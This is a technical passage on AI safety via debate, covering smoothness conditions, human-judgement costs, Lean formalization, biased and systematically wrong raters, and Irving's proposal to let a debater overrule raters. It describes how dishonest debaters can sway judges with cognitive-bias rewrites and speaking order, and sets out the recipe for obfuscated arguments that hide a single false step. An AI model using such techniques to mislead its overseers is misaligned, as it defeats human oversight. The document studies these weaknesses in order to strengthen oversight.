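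The same difficulty arises if A gives different figures for a question depending on an earlier coin flip, even if M asks that question only once per run. The induction as written applies to procedures in which each question can arise in only one way, for instance because its text includes the whole preceding transcript.

The case matters because M must repeat a question to take the majority answer of several raters. In a post on systematic human error in debate, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that M can correct for noise only if it samples the human oracle enough. UK AISI also discusses a different protocol, in which B may overrule a small fraction of the judge's answers. It says that overlapping queries from different parts of the computation make it harder to build up B's list of rejected answers gradually.

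### What did the computer check?

The model in the Lean proof differs from the written one in several ways. In the code Irving posted, A, B and the verifier each receive the whole transcript so far. This does not by itself resolve the problem of repeated questions, which depends on what the *oracle* receives.

Irving restricted the code to probability distributions with finitely many outcomes, so he did not need some technical conditions about integrals. This restriction allows a weighted coin but not a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Because the coin is part of the rules in this version, the checked proof does not cover the argument that two debaters who distrust each other can produce a fair coin by adding their numbers.

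The code also hides the oracle from the players, who can learn about it only by making queries. Lean can therefore count the queries of A, B and the verifier separately, and check the claim that the verifier's share stays small.

Definition 6.1 requires one smoothness constant K to work for every input x. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version fixes the input and varies only the other oracle, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. For example, a meta-analysis plan might be smooth for the caffeine literature but fragile for another, where a single disputed study decides the result. The Lean theorem can still give a guarantee for caffeine using the smaller K.

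Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they formalised the theorem mainly to learn Lean 4. Irving called it a fairly simple result and "just a baby step", but he wanted the basic definitions in place for later theorems. He expected those theorems to make fuller use of the code's support for several oracles, for example to represent machine heuristics that humans lack.

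## Which reasoning is smooth enough, and how many human judgements does it take?

Fragile procedures need more human answers, because the number needed grows with K². For a particular plan, K is the change in the verdict's probability divided by the largest change in any answer probability, taken for the alternative judge that makes this ratio largest.

The calculation is short for plans in which an extra yes can only help the claim, because the most damaging alternative judge then moves every answer probability in the same direction by the same amount, δ.

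### Three ways to combine many answers

Suppose M asks T different questions and outputs 1 only if every answer is yes. If raters are unanimous, lowering every probability by δ lowers the verdict's probability from 1 to (1 − δ)^T. The ratio is

[1 − (1 − δ)^T] / δ,

which approaches T as δ shrinks, so K = T. Slight disagreement among the raters barely helps. The claim counts as true only if the whole chain holds with probability above 2/3, and if the questions are all equally contested, K is then at least 0.82T. Asking a unanimous judge whether the number of yes answers is odd gives K = T as well.

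Suppose that M takes a majority vote over T questions, where T is odd, and that opinion on each is evenly split. A single answer matters only if the other T − 1 answers are tied, which happens with probability about √(2/(πT)). Changing the probability of one answer by δ therefore moves the probability of the verdict by about δ√(2/(πT)). Changing all T of them moves it by T times as much, so K is about √(2T/π).

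An exact tie has no right answer under the definition, since M outputs 1 half the time. But the closest vote that still counts as true is hardly any smoother. With 1,001 questions, each answer in that vote has to be yes with probability about 0.507, and K is 24.7, compared with 25.2 for the tie.

If each answer is yes with probability 0.7, M almost always outputs 1, and still does if every probability falls to 0.6. To reverse the verdict, the alternative judge must bring the probabilities below one half, a change of more than 0.2. The verdict's probability can't change by more than 1, so the ratio stays below 1/0.2 = 5. Changes of 0.2 or less give ratios of at most 2.5. In general, a majority vote in which each probability exceeds one half by m has K below 1/m, however many questions M asks.

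| Rule for T answers | K | K for 1,001 answers | K for 1,000,001 answers | K²/T as T grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer must be yes; raters unanimous | T | 1,001 | 1,000,001 | Grows in proportion to T |
| Majority; each yes has probability 0.5 | About √(2T/π) | 25.2 | 798 | Stays near 0.64 |
| Majority; each yes has probability 0.7 | Below 5 | 4.2 | 4.96 | Shrinks to zero |

### Why the saving stops at the square root of T

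Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the condition for saving human effort as K = o(√T), meaning that K/√T shrinks towards zero as T grows. The 0.7 vote meets this condition, but the chain does not. The tied vote is exactly on the boundary, because its K/√T stays at about 0.8 however long the vote is.

The boundary is at √T because, when T answers are each equally likely to be yes or no, the number of yes answers has a standard deviation of √T/2. Changing every probability by δ moves the expected number by Tδ. This matters once Tδ is about as large as the standard deviation, which happens when δ is around 1/√T. So the verifier must be able to detect an error of about 1/√T in a single probability. The average of N answers has an error of about 1/√N, so checking one probability takes about T answers, as many as the whole vote.

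In the caffeine example, K therefore depends on how close the pooled effect is to the threshold. If the studies point clearly one way, small errors about which ones to exclude will not change the conclusion. If the effect is right at the threshold, those errors might change it, and debate then saves few or no human judgements.

The chain is more of a problem for the theory, because many important tasks look like one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a language model that drafts a law or a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and every passage has to be correct. One query to a deterministic judge settles a debate about such a document, but with a variable judge, K is close to 1,000 for a contract of 1,000 clauses that passes only if one rater accepts each clause.

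The designer can make this plan much smoother by having M ask 25 raters about each clause and use the majority answer. If every rater would accept every clause, the alternative judge now has to lower the probability that a rater accepts each clause to about three quarters before the contract is likely to fail, and K drops from 1,000 to about 4. M asks 25 times as many questions, but the debaters predict nearly all of the answers, so humans make fewer judgements. Each copy of a question should carry its own serial number, because the published proof does not cover a plan that repeats a question. Using the majority answer also changes what the plan measures, since the majority will almost always accept a clause if only one rater in ten notices its fault.

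### What does one challenged step cost?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the expense of human judgement as the second challenge in their conference slides, and call for tight bounds on the precise number of queries. The theorem's bound is a constant when K is constant, but the constant is large. For K = 1, the protocol sets d = 150, and the verifier collects

r = 192 · 150² · ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million

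answers to the one question that B challenges. If each answer took a rater one minute, this would amount to about 166 years of full-time work.

Part of this number comes from a loose inequality. The verifier wants the raters' share to lie within 1/(8d) of the true probability at least 98% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives

P[|share − p| ≥ s] ≤ 2 exp(−2Ns²),

and setting s = 1/(8d) and the right-hand side to 1/50 gives N = 32d² ln 100. This is about 3.3 million for K = 1, a sixth of the published number. A normal approximation gives about 1.9 million in the worst case, so better statistics alone can't reduce the cost much further at this accuracy.

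| Plan | K | Published count | Hoeffding count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question decides the verdict | 1 | 19.9 million | 3.3 million |
| Majority, 70% yes, any length | 5 | 497 million | 83 million |
| Tied majority, 1,001 questions | 25.2 | 12.6 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Chain of 1,001 questions | 1,001 | 19.9 trillion | 3.3 trillion |

Both counts grow with K², because d is proportional to K and halving a sampling error takes four times as many answers. On the published count, a debate with K = 1 that ends in a challenge saves human effort only if M would ask more than about 20 million questions. For a plan with a million questions, putting every one to a rater would take about a twentieth as many answers. It would also be slightly more reliable, since a direct run of M gives the right verdict with probability above 2/3, while the theorem guarantees 3/5 for the debate.

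The figure of 20 million uses the published constants, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues trust the constants in the Lean proof more. The query-count file listed in *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* is therefore a better starting point for planning a budget, though different constants would not remove the factor of K².

The accuracy is partly the designer's choice. Setting d to 150K limits the effect of small errors on the verdict to 1/150, which is small compared with the gap between 1/3 and 1/2. If the designer uses d = 20K instead, the same proof gives a completeness of 0.59 and a soundness of 0.44. For K = 1, the Hoeffding count falls to about 59,000. With this weaker guarantee, a majority verdict needs 719 debates rather than 231 to bring its error down to 1%, but the total number of human answers still falls from about 770 million to 42 million, assuming that every debate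 ends in a challenge.

A small pool of raters also limits how many human judgements the verifier needs. If the judge is drawn at random from a panel of 5,000 qualified reviewers, each with a settled opinion, the verifier can ask all 5,000 and learn exactly what share holds each opinion.

For some plans, the smoothness condition overstates how many human judgements are needed. In the 0.7 vote with 1,001 questions, an error of 10 percentage points in every probability would leave the verdict almost certain. A tolerance suited to errors of that size would need about 15,000 answers by Hoeffding's inequality, whereas K = 5 leads to 83 million. K is so high because the definition also compares the real judge with hypothetical judges whose probabilities are different enough to reverse the verdict. However, a designer could use the wider tolerance only if they knew in advance that opinion was this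 one-sided. Other measures of fragility count wrong answers instead of shifts in probability.

### How accurately must the debaters know the judge?

The honest debater must be as accurate as the verifier, but at every step and without asking anyone. For K = 1, A's prediction of the share of raters who would say yes must be within 1/(8d) = 1/1200, or about 0.08 percentage points, of the true share. For K = 5, the limit is 1/6000.

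In the proof, A simulates about 50 million answers per step, or 50 billion in a 1,000-step debate. A language model could skip the sampling by using its predicted probability of a yes directly. But neither method makes the model's predictions of the raters' answers more accurate. If the model predicts that 74% of people would see a flaw and the real share is 75%, simulating more answers only brings the estimate closer to 74%.

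An error of one percentage point can lose the debate, because the verifier's tolerance for K = 1 is 1/600, about a sixth of a point. If an honest A makes such an error at one step, a well-informed B can challenge that step and win at least 98% of the time. An honest B needs to be just as accurate. B aborts if A's figure differs from B's own by 1/300 or more, so an error of one point can make B challenge a correct figure and lose. A dishonest A who knows where B predicts badly can give the correct figure at that step and wait for B to challenge it.

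This accuracy is hard to confirm, let alone achieve. Checking that a model is right to within 1/1200 on one question would take about as many human answers as the verifier needs. The model may generalise from people's answers on other questions, but a developer can't confirm this to the same precision for each question.

The number of steps may also be very large. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers AI systems that solve a problem in a few steps that people can't judge. Breaking those into steps people can judge may make the procedure far longer, and the debaters must predict the judge accurately on every resulting query.

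Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether the accuracy requirement could be relaxed by giving the debaters an approximately correct oracle instead of the real one. They leave the question open, but their proof gives part of an answer. It relies only on an honest debater's figures being close to the truth, so a model of the judge that is never off by more than 1/(8d) is good enough.

If debaters need only predict every share to within one percentage point, the tolerance 1/(8d) is 0.01 and d = 12.5. With K = 1, the proof then gives a completeness of 0.56 and a soundness of 0.47, which still favours the honest side. With K = 2, the completeness bound is 0.49 and the soundness bound is 0.55, so the proof no longer guarantees anything. The proof also doesn't cover a debater whose predictions are accurate for most questions but far off for a few, when nobody knows in advance which few.

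### How many bits does a verifier have to read?

Most of these human answers are needed because the judge varies, not because the argument is long. The gate-checking debate in *Debate is efficient with your time* shows the effect of length alone, because its verifier reads without error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the fewest bits such a verifier can read, from the input and the debaters' messages together, and still decide every case correctly. Unread bits do not count, however long the messages are. For a circuit of s gates, the debate query complexity is at most log₂ s + 3.

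The same method extends to harder problems. If an ordinary debate ends with a verifier that runs a long computation on the whole transcript, the debaters can argue about the verifier's circuit in the same way. A new verifier then reads only log m + 3 bits, where m is the number of gates in that circuit.

The paper's main theorem is that the problems with a debate query complexity of order log n, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in the class PSPACE/poly. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the input.

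The number of queries needed depends on the complexity of the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20, however complex the problem, which is too optimistic as a general rule. Twenty is the base-2 logarithm of a million, so the figure fits circuits about as large as the input. For a circuit of n³ gates, the bound is 63 bits, which is still very few.

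Allowing the verifier to make mistakes hardly reduces how much it must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a randomised verifier that may err a third of the time must still read at least log n − 3 bits if the answer can depend on every bit of an n-bit input. For each position in the input, they take two inputs that differ only there and have different correct answers. They then construct one transcript that could occur in a debate about either input, so the verifier must read that position to tell them apart. A verifier that reads fewer than log n − 3 bits can reach fewer than n/8 positions across all its possible runs, so it is wrong at least 7/16 of the time on an input drawn at random from these pairs.

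The randomness in this result comes from the verifier's own choice of what to read, and every bit it reads is still correct. To see the effect of noise, suppose instead that each reading fails independently with probability ε. The chance of at least one misreading is then

1 − (1 − ε)^(log s + 3) ≤ ε(log s + 3).

At ε = 1%, this risk is about 21% for a circuit of a million gates and 35% for a trillion. The risk grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size, so making the circuit a million times larger less than doubles it. The verifier is more likely than not to read everything correctly until the circuit exceeds 2^65 gates, or about 4 × 10^19.

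Even 23 bits for a million gates overstates the problem for a human judge, because 20 of them are the address of the gate that the second debater has named, which a computer can look up without error. The judge has to read only the other three bits, which are the claimed values of the gate and its two inputs. If a person misreads each of these with probability 1%, the chance of any misreading is about 3% for a circuit of any size.

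However, a gate is much simpler than a question for a human judge, because its correct output follows from its inputs. A stochastic oracle's answer is random, and checking its probability takes the millions of answers calculated above. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of human value queries on the total as an open problem.

If the noise is only in the reading, reading each of the 23 bits three times and taking the majority lowers the chance of any mistake from 21% to 0.7%. This takes only 69 readings, but it works only if the errors in repeated readings of the same bit are independent.

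## What if the judge is wrong rather than merely variable?

Asking more raters removes errors that vary from one rater to the next, but not an error that most of them share. Suppose again that nine in ten raters would call a sound caffeine study flawed because its statistics look unfamiliar. A verifier that questions twenty million raters will measure that share very precisely, but most of the raters will still be wrong about the study.

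To describe such an error, we have to compare the actual judge, O, with an ideal judge, O*. O* might be the same raters with unlimited time and the right training. A claim now counts as true if M outputs 1 with probability above 2/3 when O* answers its questions, and as false if that probability is below 1/3. The verifier can still question only O, so how much of the guarantee still holds depends on how large O's errors are and which questions they affect.

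### A small bias on every question

Raters might be slightly too ready to find fault with any study. Suppose that on every question O's probability of a yes differs from O*'s by at most ε. The smoothness condition compares M's verdict under O with its verdict under any other judge, including O*, so

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O*(x) = 1]| < Kε.

If the claim is false, M outputs 1 with probability below 1/3 when O* answers, and therefore below 1/3 + Kε when the raters do. Theorem 6.2 does not cover this case directly, because 1/3 + Kε may lie between 1/3 and 2/3, where the theorem gives no guarantee. But the proof uses the figure of 1/3 only in its last line, and we can replace it there:

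P[A wins] ≤ 1/3 + Kε + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5 + Kε.

A false claim therefore loses more often than it wins as long as Kε is below 0.1. The same substitution for a true claim gives

P[A wins] ≥ (2/3 − 1/150 − Kε) · (49/50)² ≈ 0.634 − 0.96Kε,

which stays above one half until Kε reaches about 0.14. So debate favours the side that is right by O*'s standard while Kε stays below about 0.1.

| Plan | K | Largest bias the proof allows |
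|---|---|---|
| One question decides the verdict | 1 | 10 percentage points |
| Majority, 70% yes, any length | 5 | 2 points |
| Closest majority that counts as true, 1,001 questions | 24.7 | 0.4 points |
| Chain of 1,001 questions | 1,001 | 0.01 points |

The allowed bias shrinks with the length of the plan only if K grows with it. If K is proportional to T, ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/T. A chain of 1,001 questions allows a bias of one rater in 10,000, and a chain of a million questions allows one in ten million. For the contract of 1,000 clauses, taking the majority answer of 25 raters on each clause brings K down to about 4 and raises the allowed bias to one rater in 40.

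These limits are sixty times the verifier's tolerance. For K = 1, A can lose a debate by misstating a probability by half a percentage point, yet the raters may be wrong by nearly ten points. The designer chose the tolerance so that A's uncaught errors shift the verdict by at most 1/150, whereas the raters' bias can take up the remaining margin between 2/5 and 1/2. A designer who loosens the tolerance to use fewer human answers leaves less margin for bias. With d = 20K, the soundness bound is 0.44 before bias is added, so Kε has to stay below 0.06.

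Bias also makes it harder to gain confidence by repeating the debate. If Kε is 0.05, the proof guarantees only that the right side wins 55% of debates, and Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 920 debates rather than 231 to reduce the majority verdict's error to 1%. If the bias is so large that the wrong side wins more than half the time, repetition makes the wrong verdict almost certain.

A majority vote inside M has the same weakness. Suppose O* would answer yes to a question with probability 0.45, and O with probability 0.55. If M takes the majority of 1,001 answers, it gets a yes less than 0.1% of the time from O* and more than 99.9% of the time from O, so the vote turns a ten-point bias into an almost complete reversal.

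### A large error on a few questions

The bound Kε depends only on the worst question. If the raters are right about every study except one, where they are off by 90 percentage points, ε is 0.9. In the vote over 1,001 questions with a 70% chance of a yes on each, K is 4.2, so the bound allows the verdict's probability to change by up to 3.8. The bound is uninformative here because a probability can't change by more than 1.

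In that vote, the raters could unanimously and wrongly answer no to 275 of the questions, and M would still output 1 in about 73% of runs. But a single error can reverse the result of a meta-analysis that rests on one large trial. To tell these plans apart, we have to count wrong answers, as the definition of an ε-robust computation does.

Large errors also put a truthful debater in a difficult position. Suppose O* would call a study flawed with probability 0.05, but 90% of the actual raters would call it flawed. Debater A knows both figures and has to state one.

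| A states | Meaning | If B challenges | If B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | What the ideal judge would answer | A almost certainly loses | The study stays in 95% of the time |
| 0.90 | What the raters would answer | A wins with probability above 98% | The study drops out 90% of the time |

B can do no better, because if it challenges the figure of 0.90, knowing that the study is sound, the raters confirm the figure and B loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the strategy of predicting the judge honest, and training rewards that strategy even though here it differs from telling the truth about the study.

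An explanation of the unfamiliar statistics might change the raters' minds, but only if M allows one in its query. In the caffeine example, A lists the passages from each study that support its decision. If M includes such passages in its query, the raters answer a different question, which has its own entry in the table, and that entry may be closer to O*'s. A cannot add anything to the question once B has challenged a step.

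Whether the raters' mistake matters depends on M. If M pools forty studies of similar size, wrongly dropping one will barely change the result. If the dropped study is much larger than the others, the verdict may change. A designer who suspects that raters distrust unfamiliar statistics can have M run the analysis both with and without the disputed studies. The designer could also have M give the raters an easier question, such as whether the study follows a method described in a standard textbook.

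Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the fallible judge among their open problems. They add that in practice the verifier may question a reward model instead of people, because developers generally train such a model to approximate human judgements from a limited number of samples. The reward model can add its own errors to the raters' errors. The researchers ask whether debate could verify some class of computations when the oracle errs on a limited but *arbitrary* subset of questions, or when it makes arbitrary errors on a *randomly selected* subset.

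The problem would be much easier if the raters' errors fell on a random 5% of all questions. M could then ask each question in five different wordings and take the majority answer, and the raters would get three or more of the five wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But if the errors can fall on an arbitrary 5%, they could include all five wordings of a question. Real errors are probably closer to the arbitrary case, since a rater who misunderstands a statistical method will misunderstand it in any wording.

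### Errors that a debater looks for

When A also proposes the plan, A can influence which questions the raters face. If the raters are at most slightly biased on every question, A gains little from this influence. The smoothness condition covers every input, and the plan is part of the input, so Kε limits the damage from even the most misleading plan.

Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the raters would wrongly pass one faulty plan in a million. If A tries N faulty plans at random, the chance that at least one would pass is

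1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N,

which is 63% for a million plans and more than 99% for five million. Theorem 7.2 requires every plan to fail when the claim is false, and even a very high average accuracy does not ensure that.

A does not need to intend deception. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider research tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that AI agents' work on such tasks will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. Training that rewards human approval searches for outputs that raters approve of, so it can find outputs they approve of only because of their blind spots, even if nobody is looking for those blind spots.

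*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far a debater can move human judges. Liu and colleagues generated debates about four detective stories, in which one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. Some rewrites were longer than necessary, some used technical jargon or hid logical fallacies, and others were meant to create a lasting early impression. They searched for errors on a small scale by trying each rewrite on six AI judges and keeping it only if at least one judge moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away.

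The final sample contained 369 people, each of whom judged one debate. The rewrites moved their verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. If every question in a plan had a bias of 8.6 points, Kε < 0.1 would hold only for K below about 1.2, which includes plans in which one question decides the verdict but few others.

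The comparison is rough because the participants judged whole debates, while the verifier in the stochastic protocol asks about a single step. How much of A's rhetoric the raters see then depends on how much of A's text M includes in the question. Liu and colleagues also told the AI systems which techniques to use, so the experiment does not show whether debaters would learn them through training.

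Speaking order may matter even more than rhetoric. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they sided with the first speaker about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the gap may partly reflect which suspects looked guiltier.

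It is uncertain how much an opponent helps against a debater that searches for the judge's errors. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* compares debate with consultancy, in which a single agent argues for one answer, and varies how hard the agents optimise. When the judge does not learn, consultancy becomes less accurate as the agent grows more capable, while the accuracy of debate stays flat. However, debate is only slightly more accurate than combining the judge's verdicts on many randomly masked versions of the image. So the opponent seems to protect the judge mainly by making its errors harder to exploit, rather than by locating the false step in an argument as the theory describes.

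### Letting B overrule the raters

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the UK AISI post mentioned earlier, proposes a way to make debate safe even though the raters are sometimes systematically wrong. He models human judgement as a function

H: X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. For yes-or-no questions, H is the stochastic oracle's table. The basic requirement is that M(H) be safe, meaning that the procedure would give a safe answer if people really answered all its queries.

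This requirement means that M has to handle people's errors by itself. Putting the same question to enough people overcomes noise, but overcoming systematic error requires different questions that avoid the subject on which people are wrong. Irving considers this a lot to demand, and expects that a designer will more often have a simpler procedure, N, which would be safe if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, but is unsafe with real people.

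He therefore adds an assumption about people, claim G, that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Nobody has to know which questions H gets wrong. The designer can then try to build a robust M out of N, or change the rules of the debate.

Irving's new rule lets B reject some of the raters' answers. B chooses a classifier R that marks some questions, and whenever the debate queries the raters on a marked question, B may replace their answer with any other. The marked questions may make up at most a fraction ε of μ.

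This helps because, if A's claim is false and claim G holds, B can mark exactly the questions on which H is wrong and fill in the right answers. N then runs as it would with an error-free judge, and A loses. A true claim becomes harder to defend, because B may also replace correct answers. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, A can win if and only if some argument for the claim is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

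The rule prevents some false claims from winning, but it also makes some true ones lose. In the caffeine example, a false claim might depend on a fabricated trial that the raters find convincing. B could mark the question about that trial and overrule them. But if the claim is true and depends on one excellent trial, B can overrule the raters there too, and A loses although the raters were right.

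Irving calls the rule misleading as stated, because it does not specify μ. It could be the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive, or the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to the raters. The two may be very different. Debaters might concentrate on strange questions that people seldom meet, and most of these might fall within the ε-fraction on which people are wrong.

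The protection can disappear quickly when the questions in the debates are distributed differently from μ. If no question is more than c times as likely in the debates as in μ, the raters are wrong on at most a fraction cε of the questions they receive. With ε = 1%, they could be wrong on up to 10% of questions when c = 10, and on all of them when c = 100. Measuring errors against the induced distribution avoids this problem, and a developer can find that distribution by observing the trained debaters. But the induced distribution may change whenever further training changes how they play, and claim G remains an assumption under either distribution.

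The classifier R is also too large for B to write down, since it has to cover every possible question. Irving replaces it with a form of cross-examination:

1. The debate starts with a question x.
2. The protocol saves a snapshot of B, called Cliff. Anyone can ask Cliff whether it would reject the raters' answer to a given question, and the protocol restores the snapshot after each reply.
3. The protocol draws questions from μ and puts them to Cliff, to check that it does not reject too many.
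4. A and B debate, and B may set the answer to any query that Cliff rejects.

Restoring the snapshot keeps the rejections consistent, because Cliff cannot adjust its replies to what has happened in the debate. The check in the third step requires no human answers. However, Cliff has to work out in advance which answers B will want to reject, and that could be very hard. If the debaters have limited computing power, they can also consider only sets of errors with a short enough description. Irving expects a meaningful guarantee is still possible in that case, but he is not confident.

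In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could determine ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known correct answers. He also offered a pessimistic analogy in which the human is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given program halts, μ is uniform over all programs, and the debate is about whether one particular program halts. The queries relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all queries, so B can overrule every one of them, and A can hardly win unless it can prove the answer without the oracle. The analogy suggests that μ must be narrow, because B could not overrule all the relevant queries if μ covered only those.

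Irving replied that in some cases developers can get more accurate answers by spending more, such as on larger teams with more expertise and time. Comparing those answers with the raters' gives some information about ε, provided that μ is known. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving admits that this method "isn't amazing". It measures how much rejection is possible before progress stops, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong. If the raters err on 3% of questions and progress stops at ε = 1%, developers would set ε below 1% and run the protocol without its guarantee.

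### Can more debate repair the judge?

In Irving's account, the design of M determines whether a debate includes counterarguments. Some alignment researchers consider counterarguments central. They think the judge's reasoning can fail, and that the judge will probably be wrong after the opening statements because those may be manipulative. On this view, further layers of debate are meant to correct the judge and do not necessarily allow the debate to settle harder problems.

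For example, raters might approve any study from a famous university without reading its methods. A could exploit this habit, and B could reply that the control group in one such study also drank coffee. In the oracle model, "Is this study sound?" and "Is this study sound, given that the control group drank coffee?" are separate questions with separate probabilities. Repair works if the raters' answer to the longer question is closer to the ideal judge's. The stochastic protocol can include this kind of repair only if the designer writes the exchange of objections into M.

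This approach assumes that people can recognise a manipulation once somebody explains it, and that the dishonest side eventually runs out of persuasive replies. If every argument has a persuasive answer, honest or not, the last speaker wins, so the losing side in a zero-sum debate has every reason to keep replying. Rounds spent correcting the judge also cannot be used to break down a long argument.

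The detective-story experiment gives this idea indirect support. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Only 30% of participants identified it, so most would have needed help. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. More careful readers might do better for other reasons, so neither comparison shows that pointing out the manipulation or the evidence would have changed anyone's verdict.

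The experiment did not test repair directly. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the manipulation. The 8.6 points measure how easily people can be misled when nobody points out the trick.

### Do human raters make independent errors?

If the raters do not confer, drawing a new one at random for each query makes their answers independent, as the oracle model requires. Independence means that once we know the probability of a yes to a question, one rater's answer gives no further information about the next rater's. But that probability can still be wrong by any amount.

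Three hypothetical pools of raters are each right 60% of the time on average. In the noisy pool, each rater has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. In the mixed pool, that chance is 70% on three quarters of the questions and 30% on the rest. In the divided pool, every rater is right on the same 60% of the questions and wrong on the other 40%.

| Panel size | Noisy pool | Mixed pool | Divided pool |
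|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% | 60% |
| 7 | 71% | 69% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% | 60% |

Each figure is the chance that a majority of the panel is right about a randomly chosen question. As panels grow, the noisy pool's accuracy approaches 100%, but the mixed pool's never exceeds 75% because most of its raters are wrong on the same quarter of the questions. With three or seven raters, the two pools are almost equally accurate, so it is hard to distinguish random variation from shared error in an experiment with small panels.

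This makes it hard to draw conclusions from the group results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technological developments. In the debates, two copies of an AI model defended opposing statements. The researchers balanced the participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. For people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading it to 57.6% afterwards.

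Carro and colleagues reanalysed the human data as if groups of judges had voted. With majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The 65.3% is the highest figure for human judges in the study, but voting may have contributed little to it. In the combined data used for the votes, individual judges were right about 61% of the time after the debate. If they had been equally accurate on every question, a majority of three would have been right about 67% of the time. The actual majority-vote figure of 62.5% is lower, as would be expected if some questions misled most of the judges, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

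The study used panels of three and seven AI judges. In the panels that voted, all the judges were copies of one model. The researchers told each judge to hold either a true or a false general belief, with one belief or the other in the majority by a single judge. Majority voting was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the researchers chose how many judges would hold the false belief, this result shows that a shared error can persist in a larger panel, but not how often people share one.

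Discussion can also make answers less independent. When three copies of the same AI model deliberated, those in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time and those in the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. The human judges' accuracy barely changed after discussion in groups of two to four, from 63.0% to 62.2%. A verifier that needs independent answers should therefore collect them separately.

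It also matters whether one rater answers several questions. Carro and colleagues chose their statements so that a false general belief would lead to false answers on related points. For example, somebody who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to be wrong about several questions on their history. Suppose half of all raters hold this belief and answer ten such questions wrongly, while the other half answer them correctly. The chance that all ten answers are wrong is one half if one rater answers every question, but about one in a thousand if ten different raters answer one each. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues likewise warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in AI oversight.

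Using new raters for every query does not remove an error that comes from the evidence itself. Suppose forty caffeine studies all use the same faulty exam, and there is a 10% chance that the fault is invisible to all raters. If M treats the forty approvals as independent, it will calculate a 1 in 10^40 chance that raters missed a fault in every study. The actual chance is 10%, because if raters can't see the fault in one study, they can't see it in the others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* identifies aggregating correlated evidence as a problem that debate does not yet have a good solution for.

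## Do other stability conditions do better?

The smoothness constant K describes a whole procedure, and the protocol that relies on K makes the debaters carry out that procedure in full. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large piece of software, for which A would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance.

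A recursive debate avoids this work. A splits the claim into sub-claims, B picks one it considers false, A splits that one, and so on until a person can judge what remains. If each claim has 99 sub-claims and the debate goes three levels deep, the full argument ends in 970,299 questions, but the debaters follow only one path through it. The method depends on B knowing which sub-claim to pick.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

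Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested recursive debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose A claims that a very large number x is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x. Both debaters can run a fast test that proves x is not prime, so they know that at least one of A's claims is false. But finding out which one would mean factoring x, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

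Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for defending a false statement F that needs no special mathematics. A picks a statement S that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts "S" and "if S, then F". Together these prove F, so one of them must be false, but only somebody who knows whether S is true can tell which. A can then defend each of the two in the same way. After twenty rounds there are about a million assertions, exactly one of which is false.

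An honest argument can look almost the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. It may also be long and depend on every step, and its opponent can also say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Finding that the steps it checks are correct does little to help the judge tell the two apart, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is correct too. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws, which means that it must be either small or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws.

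Later work tries to define "robust enough" precisely. Nobody writes out the whole computation in a recursive debate, so nobody can measure its K. But the debaters can examine each split of a claim into sub-claims when A proposes it, and two of the newer conditions apply to a single split.

### Letting B estimate instead of search

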